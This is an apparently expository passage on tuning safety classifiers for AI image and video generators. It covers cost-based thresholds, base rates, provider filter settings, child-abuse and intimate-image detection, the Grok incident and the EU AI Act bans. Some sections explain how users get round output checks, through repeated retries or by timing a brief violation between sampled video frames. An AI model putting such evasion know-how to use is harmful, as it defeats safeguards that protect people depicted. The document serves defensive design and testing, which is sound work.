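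OpenAI publishes the area under the curve for its moderation model, but this figure averages over many thresholds, including some that nobody would use. Two classifiers can have the same area even if one is far more precise at 95% recall. A team that needs 95% recall should compare their precision at that level.

### Putting a price on each error

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives an image a probability p of being violating. If the service shows the image, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of showing a violating image. If it blocks the image, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block, where C_block is the cost of blocking a benign one. The service should block when

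p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

and rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1 / 51, or about 0.02. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss. The same rule gave the ratio of four in the earlier bikini-edit example, where 20% of users lacked permission, because 1 / (1 + 4) is 0.2.

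A threshold of 0.02 follows from treating a miss as 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless image. It sounds strict because an image right at the threshold has a 98% chance of being harmless. Someone who objects to blocking that image is objecting to the 50-to-1 ratio, and it is better to debate the ratio openly than to settle it by picking a round number for the threshold.

The costs need not be in money, because only their ratio matters. That ratio can vary within a category, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each item can have its own threshold when costs differ between items. A service could therefore set a lower nudity threshold for edits of uploaded photographs, which may show a real person, than for drawings made from a written prompt.

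The rule gives the wrong threshold if the probabilities are wrong, according to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026). A team that doesn't trust its calibration can try every threshold on a labelled set, add up the errors at each one, weighted by how serious they are, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. This method doesn't need calibrated scores, but the set must contain violations in realistic proportions, or the team must reweight the errors to correct for the difference.

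### Fixing a limit instead

Some teams will not want to weigh a sexual image of a child against inconvenience to other users, and the law may not let them. They can instead set a minimum recall and accept the resulting over-blocking, much as OpenAI favoured recall when it tuned its classifier for photorealistic children. For minor harms on a busy service, a maximum false-positive rate makes more sense because it limits how many people the check can wrongly refuse. The cost rule suits the many harms in between, such as gore or suggestive poses, where the team can at least agree on a rough ratio between the harm of a missed violation and the harm of a wrong refusal.

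Each kind of limit constrains only one type of error. Requiring 99% recall instead of 95% might multiply wrongful blocks by ten, and capping false positives might leave recall at 30%. *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a children's video service that sends flagged items to human reviewers and sets two limits for violence, at least 80% recall and at least 60% precision. For every 100 violent videos, a check exactly at those limits would catch 80, miss 20 and wrongly flag about 53 nonviolent ones, or 0.375 misses for each false alarm.

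The paper advises checking both limits directly instead of relying on that ratio. A check that missed 60 of the 100 videos and wrongly flagged 160 others would have the same ratio of 0.375, but its recall would be 40% and its precision 20%.

A measured recall of 90% also doesn't guarantee a true recall of 90%. With 300 violating test images, the check would have to catch 281 of them, or 93.7%, for the 95% confidence interval to lie entirely above 90%.

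### When violations are rare

Most teams would be pleased with an output check that has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows how such a check would perform on one million outputs at two base rates.

| | 0.1% violating | 10% violating |
|---|---|---|
| Violating outputs | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Caught | 950 | 95,000 |
| Shown to users | 50 | 5,000 |
| Benign outputs blocked | 9,990 | 9,000 |
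| Precision | 8.7% | 91.3% |

At the lower base rate, about 91% of blocked pictures are harmless. To reach 50% precision at that rate without losing recall, the team would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.095%.

A good prompt check lowers the output check's precision further. If the prompt check stops three-quarters of the violating requests before generation, only about 250 of every million images reaching the output check violate policy. The output check catches about 238 of them but still blocks nearly 10,000 benign images, so its precision falls to 2.3%. Low precision at this stage can therefore be a sign that the earlier safeguards work.

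The best threshold changes too. On the test set behind the precision–recall curve, with a miss 50 times as costly as a wrong block, the 0.3 threshold is the cheapest of the three. It makes 10 misses and 135 wrongful blocks, for a total cost of 10 × 50 + 135 = 635, compared with 1,045 at 0.5 and 2,009 at 0.7. But if the same check screens a million live outputs of which 1,000 are violating, the order reverses:

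| Threshold | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 400 | 9,990 | 29,990 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 49,950 | 59,950 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 149,850 | 154,850 |
| No check | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

At these prices, two of the three thresholds are worse than having no output check.

The cost rule still holds, but it needs probabilities that are right for live traffic. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, explains how to adjust a threshold when the proportions change. The test set has one violating image for every 9 benign ones and the live service has one for every 999, so the odds that an image is violating are 111 times lower in live use. A score of 0.5, calibrated on the test set, therefore means a live probability of about 0.009. To block at a live probability of 0.02, the team has to set the test-set threshold at about 0.69. This adjustment assumes that the two kinds of traffic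 differ only in their proportions, which is doubtful for a test set full of borderline cases. The team therefore uses the result as a starting point and checks it on real traffic.

The choice of model can also depend on the base rate, the share of content that is harmful. In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest total penalty for misses and false alarms when 5% or less of the content was harmful, even though it missed more than half of the harmful items. It raised few false alarms, which account for most of the total at low base rates. When a miss was penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm, models with lower miss rates did better.

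### Seven small error rates

If the seven independent category checks in the earlier example each wrongly blocked 0.5% of benign images instead of 1%, the system would still block 1 − 0.995^7, or about 3.4%, of benign images. That is about 34,000 per million, although each category's team could accurately report a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

Independence is close to the worst case here. The total would be 3.5% if no two checks ever wrongly blocked the same image, and 0.5% if they all wrongly blocked exactly the same images. A team can measure its own total by running all the checks on one set of benign images and counting the images that at least one check blocks.

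It is safer to set the overall false-positive rate first and then divide it among the checks. To keep wrongful blocks to 1% overall, seven independent checks can each have a false-positive rate of about 0.14%. An equal split would be wasteful, though, because severe harms deserve a larger share than mild swearing on a poster. Errors also accumulate across the frames of a video, where there may be hundreds of chances to make one.

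### Between showing and blocking

A third option is to generate another picture. If the request was innocent and the first result came out too revealing, the user waits a little longer and gets something acceptable. But retries also give a hostile user extra attempts. Suppose a prompt produces a violating image 90% of the time, and the check catches 95% of those. With one attempt, the chance that the user sees a violating image is 4.5%. If the service automatically retries after each block, up to three attempts in all, the chance rises to about 11.6%. A service should therefore limit retries and avoid them in its most serious categories. OpenAI tells developers not to resend a blocked request automatically without changing the prompt or the input images.

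The service can also set two thresholds and send doubtful images, those that score between them, to a slower, more accurate model. It shows images that score below the lower threshold and blocks those that score above the upper one.

In the base-rate example, the check flagged 10,940 of a million outputs. Suppose 500 of them score above the upper threshold, and 450 of those are violating. The service blocks these immediately and sends the other 10,440, which include 500 violations, to a reasoning model. If that model catches 90% of the violations it receives and wrongly blocks 10% of the benign images, the result is as follows:

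| | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Violating outputs caught | 950 | 900 |
| Violating outputs shown | 50 | 100 |
| Benign outputs blocked | 9,990 | 1,044 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 46% |

Only about 1% of requests wait for the slower model. If a miss counts as much as 50 wrong blocks, the weighted error total falls by about half, from 12,490 to 6,044. If a miss counts as much as 200, the single threshold is better, because adding the second model lets 50 more violations through. The team could lower the first threshold to recover some of the lost recall, since a false alarm now usually causes a delay of a few seconds instead of a refusal.

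Human reviewers could examine the doubtful band instead, but the largest services produce far too many images. If OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week and 1% fall in the band, reviewers spending ten seconds on each would need about 111,000 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time staff. Users would also have to wait. Human review before display is more realistic for a small service or a film studio's advertising campaign, while a large service can use people for appeals and account decisions.

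Review only helps if the model's errors are among the images it is unsure about. When Hu sent the least confident half of the decisions to a reviewer, the error rate on the remaining half was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, down from 17.3% overall. The rate on the remaining half for OLMo-2-7B was still 24.7%, because that model was often confidently wrong.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to predict when a moderation model had made a mistake, using signals such as the probabilities behind its answer. They estimated that a human review costs about 64% as much as an error, so a review is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 64%. They based the cost of errors on the business lost when customers leave. That is a sensible measure for a company, but it leaves out the harm to a woman whose face appears in someone else's picture,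 who may never have been a customer. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, any decision with more than a 2% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing.

Their system also lets the model answer that the evidence is unclear, as with a blurred frame, or that the policy doesn't cover the case. Senior reviewers handle the first kind of uncertainty, and the people who write the policy handle the second. They found that asking the model to reason step by step inflated its confidence and harmed its calibration. A team that uses a reasoning model for the doubtful band should therefore test that model's scores before setting a threshold on them.

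### The settings that services offer

Developers who build on another company's generator usually choose from a few preset levels. A level can simply be a cutoff on a risk score. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a text guard that scores risk from 0 to 100 and blocks at 20 or above in strict use, 40 in moderate use and 60 in loose use. The large image services reveal less about what their levels do.

| Service | Levels | Default for generated images |
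|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "auto", "low" | "auto" |
| Google's Imagen | Block most, some or few | Block some |
| Microsoft | Low, medium or high severity, or off | Low |

OpenAI's *Create image* reference page describes "low" as less restrictive filtering and "auto" as the default. OpenAI's guide says "auto" seeks to limit certain categories of potentially age-inappropriate content, but it does not list the categories or give the thresholds. When the service blocks a request, the developer can learn whether the input or the output caused the block and see a broad category such as "violence", but not the score. An outside developer therefore can't draw a precision–recall curve for the check and can only run a test set at both levels and compare the results.

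Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes three filter levels for Imagen, a family of image generators, and a separate setting that allows people of all ages, allows only adults, or excludes people and faces altogether. The setting for people is a policy decision rather than a threshold, since a furniture shop might exclude faces without considering them harmful. Imagen 4 allows all ages by default, while many older versions allow only adults, so an upgrade can change what a service generates even if the developer leaves the settings alone.

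Google can also return scores for categories such as violence, but according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, it rounds them to one decimal place and gives none for blocked images. A customer therefore can't apply a threshold of 0.02 or use the scores to judge how many blocks were mistakes. Some filters have no visible scores. When Google blocks two pictures out of four, the response may contain only the other two, unless the developer has asked for the reasons. Google's two pages differ on whether it supplies those reasons by default, so it is best to request them.

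Microsoft's content safety service instead rates severity, giving each image a level of 0, 2, 4 or 6 for each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the level indicates how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. The cost rule needs a probability, so it doesn't apply directly to these levels. A single severity level also can't show whether the classifier has found a slight chance of a beheading or a definite bruise, which are quite different risks.

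By default, Microsoft blocks content rated low severity or higher for image generators, and medium or higher for text models. The image setting is strict, since the low level includes light injuries and weapons on display under violence, and fashion modelling under sexual content. Microsoft lists "nudity in artwork" as low but "soft nudity in artwork" as medium, so it is hard to predict which level a nude painting will get.

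The names of the settings can also mislead. Microsoft calls "low" the least restrictive threshold and "high" the most restrictive, but "low" flags mild content and anything more severe, while "high" flags only the most severe. A developer who trusted those descriptions and chose "high" for a children's service would get the weakest filter short of turning it off.

Developers complain about over-blocking. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes asking for six pictures of a goth aerobics television show with the level set to "low". The output check blocked the whole request as sexual, while ChatGPT produced a picture from the same prompt. Another user reports refusals for a woman getting ready for a party, and a third reports no such trouble. These reports don't show how often over-blocking happens, because people whose requests succeed have little reason to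 post. Some of the blocks may also have been correct, since nobody in the thread could see the blocked pictures. ChatGPT may also rewrite the prompt, in which case its check would apply to different pictures from the API's.

The check probably blocked all six pictures because of something they had in common, such as the leotards. Even if it wrongly blocked one picture in ten, independent mistakes would remove a whole batch of six only once in a million requests. Because pictures from the same prompt can share a trigger, a developer who counts blocked images instead of blocked prompts will overestimate how much independent evidence there is.

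### Choosing on one set and testing on another

A team should never choose a threshold on the set it uses to report results. Suppose it wants 95% recall and has 300 violating images. It sorts them by score and picks the highest threshold that catches 285. Measured recall on those images will be 95% however good or bad the classifier is, but recall on new images could easily be 92%.

Thresholds should be chosen on validation data and frozen before testing. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) does this for each detector, trying 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and keeping the one with the best average of recall and specificity. A team that also corrects its scores with a temperature should fit the temperature on data separate from the final test set.

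Setting a threshold for a very low false-positive rate requires a lot of data. With 3,000 benign validation images, a threshold that allows 0.1% false positives depends on the three highest-scoring images, and a single unusual one, such as a picture of strawberry jam, can move it. Unlabelled traffic can help when violations are much rarer than false alarms, because the overall block rate is then close to the false-positive rate. In the base-rate example, the check blocks 1.09% of all outputs and 1% of benign ones. This estimate fails once violations and false alarms are about equally common among the blocked images.

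The threshold also has to change when the model does. A new guard might rank images better than the old one but give lower scores, reaching 95% recall at 0.12 instead of 0.30. If the team leaves the threshold at 0.30, recall could fall. OpenAI promised in 2024 that its moderation scores would be much more consistent across future models, but it still warns that policies based on those scores may need recalibration as it continues to upgrade the model.

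Smaller changes can have the same effect. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt, the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in four of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. A new generator can also shift an unchanged guard's scores, because the images being scored are different.

Before any of these changes goes live, the team can run both the old and new versions on stored labelled images and a sample of current traffic, with only the old version making decisions. The team then uses the validation images to pick a new threshold and the test set to confirm it. After the switch, the team can catch problems early, without labels, by watching the block rate. If it jumps from 1.1% to 2% overnight while users' requests stay the same, the threshold is probably wrong, and the team should look at a sample of the newly blocked images that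 day.

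## Sexual content involving minors and intimate images of real people

Sexual images of children are the clearest case in which a team should not use the cost rule to trade missed violations against wrongful blocks. Nonconsensual intimate images of real people are nearly as clear a case, because an image that gets out once can harm the person for years. In both categories the acceptable number of misses is near zero, although no classifier achieves that.

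Images also often lack the facts needed to decide whether they break policy. A face doesn't show whether a person is 17 or 19, and a nude image doesn't show whether the woman in it consented to it or is even real. For child abuse material, a team can't measure recall the usual way, by collecting 300 violating images, because making or keeping them is a crime in most countries. Services therefore combine several controls that use different evidence, and test them indirectly.

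### Matching known images

Many services compare uploads with known abuse images using hashes, which are short codes computed from a picture. Organisations that may lawfully handle the abuse images compile the list of hashes, so a service can check uploads without holding those images.

To compute a simple hash, a program shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a 64-bit code. A smaller copy of a photograph might differ from the original in two or three bits, while two unrelated photographs differ in about 32. A service could count two pictures as a match if their codes differ in 10 bits or fewer.

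That limit would be too loose for a long list. If the bits of unrelated pictures were random, about one pair in 100 million would match by chance, so with a million hashes on the list, one innocent upload in 100 would match something. Longer hashes reduce the number of false matches, and a second check before acting removes most of the rest. OpenAI uses a matching tool called Safer, from the child-protection organisation Thorn, and says that confirmed matches lead to reports and account bans.

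Hash matching cannot recognise a newly generated image, because its hash is not yet on any list. The hash records a picture's pattern of light and dark rather than its subject, so a new abuse image is no closer to the listed ones than an unrelated photograph is. Matching is mainly useful at upload, where it can stop someone from using a known image as source material. It also helps once a hotline has found and listed a generated image, because other services can then recognise copies.

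### Classifiers for new images

A service needs a classifier to detect material that nobody has hashed. In 2025 OpenAI ran one from Thorn on uploads and generated images, and used a separate moderation classifier to block generated sexual content involving minors. A small company can't get the same protection from OpenAI's free Moderation API, because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

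Abuse material is so rare among outputs that most of these classifiers' flags can be wrong. If one output in 100,000 is abuse material, a classifier with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate will catch 990 of the 1,000 abuse images in 100 million outputs. It will also flag about 100,000 innocent pictures, so only about 1% of its flags will be right. Withholding those pictures does little harm, but reporting the innocent people who requested them for child abuse would be unacceptable. A service therefore needs a low threshold for blocking and a much stricter test, normally with a trained reviewer, before it accuses anyone.

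US federal law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but doesn't require the provider to search for it. The European Union also lets providers search voluntarily. The temporary framework that allows this runs until April 3, 2028, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, a network of 58 hotlines that handle CSAM reports. The EU is still negotiating a permanent regulation on what providers must detect, report and remove.

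A service's content policy partly determines how much it relies on age estimates. OpenAI's 2025 rules aimed to prevent all erotic imagery, so a sexual image of a 17-year-old who looked 20 broke them regardless of the age a classifier assigned. A service that allows adult nudity must also judge age correctly. If its check for sexual content has 98% recall, its check for minors has 97%, and their errors are independent, the two together catch 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%, of sexual images of minors. It would therefore miss about 5% of these images, compared with 2% for a service that used the same sexual-content check to block all sexual content.

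A wholly generated person has no real age, so the policy has to refer to apparent age. The labelling guidelines have to specify what happens when some raters estimate 16 and others 20. For this category, a sensible rule is to count the person as a minor if any trained rater seriously thinks they are one.

### What tuning toward "child" costs adults

OpenAI published unusually specific results for the classifier that enforced its 2025 ban on editing photographs of children. The classifier sorted each upload into one of three groups: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 images, about half of which showed a photorealistic person. The published rates convert to roughly these counts:

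| | Images | Recall | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.97 | 1,080 | 33 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.776 | 713 | 206 |

The classifier's precision for "child" was 0.80, so it gave that label to about 1,350 images (1,080 / 0.80), and about 270 of them did not show a photorealistic child.

Most of the 270 images wrongly labelled "child" showed adults. The classifier recognised 99% of photorealistic people as people, so it can have placed only about 20 of them in the "no person" group. It must therefore have labelled at least 186 of the 206 misjudged adults "child". The other 60 to 80 or so wrong labels went to drawings and other images that weren't photorealistic. The classifier was tuned to choose "child" in doubtful cases, and it treated about one adult in five as a child.

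The test set contained more children than adults, and few services would see that mix in their uploads. Suppose 10,000 people upload a portrait and 500 of the portraits show children. At the same error rates, the classifier stops 485 of the children's portraits and about 2,000 of the adults'. Precision drops from 80% to about 20%, so four out of five refused portraits show adults. Precision may be higher in practice, because OpenAI may have picked difficult faces for its test. But the errors will fall more heavily on adults who look young, and a woman of 22 with a round face could be refused every time.

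This trade-off was defensible for the 2025 service because a wrongly refused adult lost only one feature of a picture tool, and the 15 children's portraits that got through still had to pass the other checks. It would be harder to defend if the same label triggered a report or closed an account.

OpenAI promised in 2025 to improve the person classifier with better models and better test sets. The detection tool it announced in November 2026 looks for abuse material, whereas the classifier also had to recognise a child in an ordinary school photograph, so the tool is not a direct successor. For Images 2.5, a general guard model reads the upload and the prompt together and may have taken over some of the classifier's work. The 2025 figures are therefore good evidence of the drawbacks of tuning toward "child", but they don't measure the current service.

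### Identity and consent

For adults, the service needs to know whether the image shows a real person and whether that person agreed to it. An uploaded photograph or a name in the prompt usually shows whether the person is real, but the service has to get evidence of consent elsewhere.

In 2025 OpenAI tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, but adult public figures had to opt out. Opting out is practical for an actor with an agent, but it does little for a private person, who has no reason to expect that a colleague will upload her photograph and won't know which of dozens of services to contact. Under an opt-in system, a service needs a person's permission before it generates their likeness. With Sora 2, its 2025 video generator, OpenAI let people record their own likeness and choose who could use it.

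A service could also compare the upload with a live photograph of the user. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests to put someone in a bikini, 200 were made without permission. Suppose that in 700 of the other 800 the user is the person in the picture, and in the remaining 100 the user has a friend's permission. If the face check accepts 95% of genuine matches and 0.5% of false ones, it allows 665 of the 700 and one of the 200. It also refuses the 100 users who have a friend's permission, because comparing faces can't establish permission. In total the service wrongly refuses 135 people, compared with 800 under an outright ban, and wrongly allows one request, compared with 200 if it allowed them all. However, it has to process users' faces, which many of them will dislike, and it still needs an age check, because a 15-year-old can match her own photograph.

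A stored "yes" may also not record the limits of a person's consent. A fashion model who lets a shop show her in its dresses has not agreed to a nude version. A useful consent record would therefore state who agreed, to what kind of image, for whom and until when, and the output check would need to use that record.

### Testing without the images

Teams usually test detection of child abuse material by testing its two elements separately. They can test the "sexual" classifier on lawful images of adults, and the "minor" classifier on ordinary photographs of clothed children, obtained with their parents' permission. They can add images of young-looking adults of known age to measure false alarms. The service then blocks any output that both classifiers flag, using much lower thresholds than it would for either classifier alone.

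Separate tests leave the combination untested. A classifier trained on family photographs may have learned to recognise children partly from school uniforms, toys and playgrounds. If so, its recall will fall when those cues are missing, and the separate test will not reveal it. Varying the clothes and backgrounds in the lawful photographs, or cropping the photographs to the face, can expose some of this dependence.

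The team can test its prompt check with the image generator disconnected, so that a failure creates a log entry but no image. When outside researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied Grok's output, they similarly took steps to avoid opening or reviewing abuse material.

Only an organization with legal authority to hold abuse images can test the classifier on them directly. It can run the classifier on its own machines and return only the counts. It would need to test about 3,000 abuse images without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the classifier misses no more than one in 1,000.

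The law on testing systems that might generate such material differs between countries. A recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, mentions red-teaming and evaluation as legitimate reasons to use such a system. But recitals only explain the binding articles that follow them, and this one relies on a "without right" defence under national law. A company that tests lawfully in one member state therefore can't assume that the same test is lawful in another.

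In November 2025, the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce abuse images. US federal law in 2025 covered computer-generated abuse images indistinguishable from pictures of a real child and contained no general exemption for safety testing, so a developer risked prosecution if a test produced one. OpenAI said in 2025 that its red-teaming in this area followed Thorn's recommendations.

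Because of these limits, a developer that reports 99% recall on "child safety" may have measured it on refused prompts, ordinary photographs or real abuse material held by an authorised partner. An outsider should interpret the figure very differently in each case.

### Grok in January 2026

The best-documented failure of these controls happened on X. Use of Grok's image tools jumped on December 29, 2025, after Elon Musk announced a feature that let users edit, with one click, any picture posted there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced and posted over the next 11 days.

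Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. An AI tool flagged 12,995 (65%) as photorealistic and sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712 images, or about 190 a minute. To count sexualised images of children, they used AI to find candidates and then checked by eye whether the person was clearly under 18. They found 101, which scales up to 23,338.

With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. Chance matters more for the children's figure, because 101 cases are consistent with about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

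The tool's errors are a larger source of doubt about the total. The Center gives the tool's F1 score as 95%. If the tool caught every sexualised image, that score would imply a precision of about 90% and a true total of about 2.7 million. If every flag was right, it would imply a recall of about 90% and a total of about 3.3 million. Either way, the total is in the millions. Manual checking will have removed most false alarms from the children's figure, but nobody reviewed the images the AI had not flagged, and the researchers left out teenagers whose age was unclear. The figure of 23,000 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

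The definition was wide enough to include anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, so an ordinary beach picture would count as well as the transparent bikinis and women dressed only in tape that the Center describes. The researchers also did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell how many people had consented, how many pictures were edits, or how many originals were already sexualised. It would therefore be wrong to describe the 3 million as images of undressed victims. But it is fair to conclude that an output check with even a modest ability to detect revealing pictures of real people would have had a very large number of images to stop.

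X first restricted the feature to paying users, on January 9. That reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did nothing to check what they made. The technical restrictions on undressing people followed on January 14, more than two weeks after the surge began. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation by the magazine WIRED had found sexualised images of prominent women still available on Grok's platform. xAI removed the links that WIRED had found. The images' presence suggests that xAI was not applying the checks it had promised for new requests to the images it hosted, though it doesn't prove that Grok generated them after the January changes.

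Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission both opened investigations into X in January. EU lawmakers also amended the AI Act.

### What the EU now prohibits

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has contained two bans added through the Digital Omnibus. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

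A company that offers an image generator breaks these rules if the system is meant to make such material, as "nudification" apps are. A company that offers a general-purpose service breaks them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light.

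The ban applies to users of a system only if their purpose is to make such material. A photo studio that generates a nude by accident has not broken it. The AI Act's rules for users also exclude people acting privately, so generating a nude from a classmate's photo at home is a matter for criminal law.

The bans translate fairly directly into classifier targets, and most of them need more than the finished picture. For the ban on intimate images, a service would have to answer these:

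| Question | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| Does the result realistically show intimate parts or sexual activity? | Finished image |
| Is the person identifiable? | Upload, prompt and finished image |
| Does the result expose more than the original did? | Upload and finished image |
| Did the person explicitly agree to this image? | A consent record |

The third question comes from an exception for edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of any sexual activity. The ban therefore covers removing the last piece of clothing but not brightening an existing nude photograph. The recitals explain the other questions. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so a believable nude of a politician standing on the Moon would count but a cartoon would not. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must cover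 that particular generation or edit.

The European Union's ban lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and expressly excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. It therefore doesn't cover an ordinary bikini edit of a stranger, the kind of image most associated with the Grok scandal, though other laws may. It also doesn't cover edits that remove a woman's hijab. A service that wants to protect people from either kind of edit has to write its own policy.

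Breaches can cost up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the rules, and people can also complain or go to court. On the day the bans took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. Criminal law is changing more slowly. INHOPE notes that the EU's institutions provisionally agreed in June on a revised directive covering AI-generated abuse material, but they must formally adopt it before member states can write it into national law.

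### Is "reasonable and adequate" clear enough?

A company that runs a general image service could object that it can't tell whether it complies. The law sets no maximum miss rate. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts an easier standard, measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital also judges safeguards against the state of the art, which changes with every new guard model. The European Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, five weeks after the bans began to apply. Because the law imposes large fines for misses and none for over-blocking, a cautious company will probably refuse some swimwear try-ons and medical illustrations that the law deliberately doesn't ban.

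The counterargument is that a fixed limit on the miss rate would have been worse. A miss rate means little without the prompts used to measure it, and a company could meet a 1% limit by choosing an easy test. A limit that is right for a large service with its own website would also make no sense for a model that people download and run at home. The recital instead lists measures that could count, including data cleaning, refusal training, output controls, content classifiers and ways for people to report abuse. It also requires that the chosen measures "demonstrably" work, including against foreseeable attempts to get around them. Companies can offer dated test results and a log of how quickly they fixed reported failures as evidence. A company that launched a one-click editing tool with no output check would have no such evidence and would fail under any reading of the requirement.

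That answer is convincing for the worst cases but leaves less extreme ones unresolved. Suppose a service's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to undress a photograph. Judged by a single attempt, prevention seems reliable. But if attempts succeed independently of one another, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the picture, so the outcome could also count as reproducible. Until the final guidelines or a court settles the point, a team would do well to measure and reduce the chance of success over as many attempts as a determined user could make. For example, suspending the feature for an account after five blocked attempts would cut the same user's chance to about 5%.

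## Checking video

A video can break the policy for only half a second. It can also break the policy even if every frame would pass an image check, because the harm can lie in the order of events, the speech or the words on the screen. Google's newer video model generates 15-second clips (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). At 24 frames per second, such a clip contains 360 frames, and the output check has to make a single decision to show or block them and any soundtrack.

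### When the harm is in the action

Many video generators can animate a picture supplied with the prompt. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of hands next to a knife. A prompt for the hands to pick up the knife and chop vegetables produces a cooking video, while a prompt for them to stab the person they belong to produces a video of self-harm. The starting picture is the same in both cases, so checking the upload alone can't show which video will result.

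A prompt check could catch the stabbing request from its wording, but in other requests both the prompt and the picture look ordinary. In another of the paper's examples, the user supplies pictures of two presidential candidates and asks for "these two people" to hug. The result is a realistic video of a meeting that never happened.

The benchmark contains 392 pairs of pictures and prompts in ten categories of harm. Ma and colleagues ran one guard model on the prompts alone and another on the pictures alone, and reported a failure rate of 80% across seven of the categories. Even for self-harm, one of the categories where the guards did best, the text guard stopped only 35% of the original prompts and 9% of their Chinese translations. This is good evidence for checking the prompt and the picture together. The researchers didn't test a guard on the finished videos, so the study provides no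 evidence about output checks.

The benchmark also compares five video generators, all from 2024 or earlier. Runway's Gen-3 Turbo produced the least harmful videos, with an average unsafety score of 17.1 compared with 44.5 for the worst model, CogVideoX. But it also scored lowest for quality and struggled with a harmless request for a woman dancing on a road, so some of its apparent safety was probably a failure to follow the prompt. Newer generators follow instructions better, so services can't rely on such failures to prevent harmful videos.

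A check that examines frames one at a time can miss an action, even if it examines every frame. For example, Ma and colleagues count removing religious attire as an act of hate or discrimination. If a video shows a stranger pulling off a woman's headscarf, the early frames show her wearing it and the later ones show her with loose hair, so an image classifier would pass them all. Only a model that receives several frames in order can recognise the removal.

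### How many frames to check

Running a guard model on every frame is expensive, so most systems check a sample. If the frames are evenly spaced and the violation is shorter than the gap between them, the chance of sampling it is:

chance = length of the violation / gap between sampled frames

If frames are sampled two seconds apart, a half-second flash of nudity appears in a sampled frame 0.5 / 2 = 25% of the time. Even a perfect image classifier would therefore miss it in three videos out of four. If the classifier recognises only 80% of such frames, the chance of catching it falls to 20%.

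In *SANA-Streaming*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a model that edits minute-long videos in real time on a consumer graphics card. As a practical output check, they suggest a much sparser sample, running an image classifier on frames from the beginning, middle and end of each video. The table compares this sample with regular sampling for a violation lasting half a second, assuming a perfect classifier.

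| Frames checked | 15-second video | 60-second video |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning, middle and end | At most 10% | At most 2.5% |
| One every 2 seconds | 25% | 25% |
| One every second | 50% | 50% |
| One every half-second | 100% | 100% |

Checking three frames is enough when the violation lasts the whole video, as when an edit undresses someone from start to finish, but is almost useless when the violation is brief. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking all frames or short clips where requirements are stricter. They give no test results for any of these safeguards. In live broadcasting, one of the uses they have in mind, viewers have already watched the beginning by the time the service can sample the end.

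A fixed schedule also lets users evade the check once they work out the timing. If a service always checks the frames at 0, 2 and 4 seconds, a user can ask for something to happen briefly at the three-second mark. Starting the sample at a random point stops users from knowing which frames will be checked. But if those frames are two seconds apart, a user who keeps trying will still get a half-second violation through three times out of four.

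### Turning frame scores into one decision

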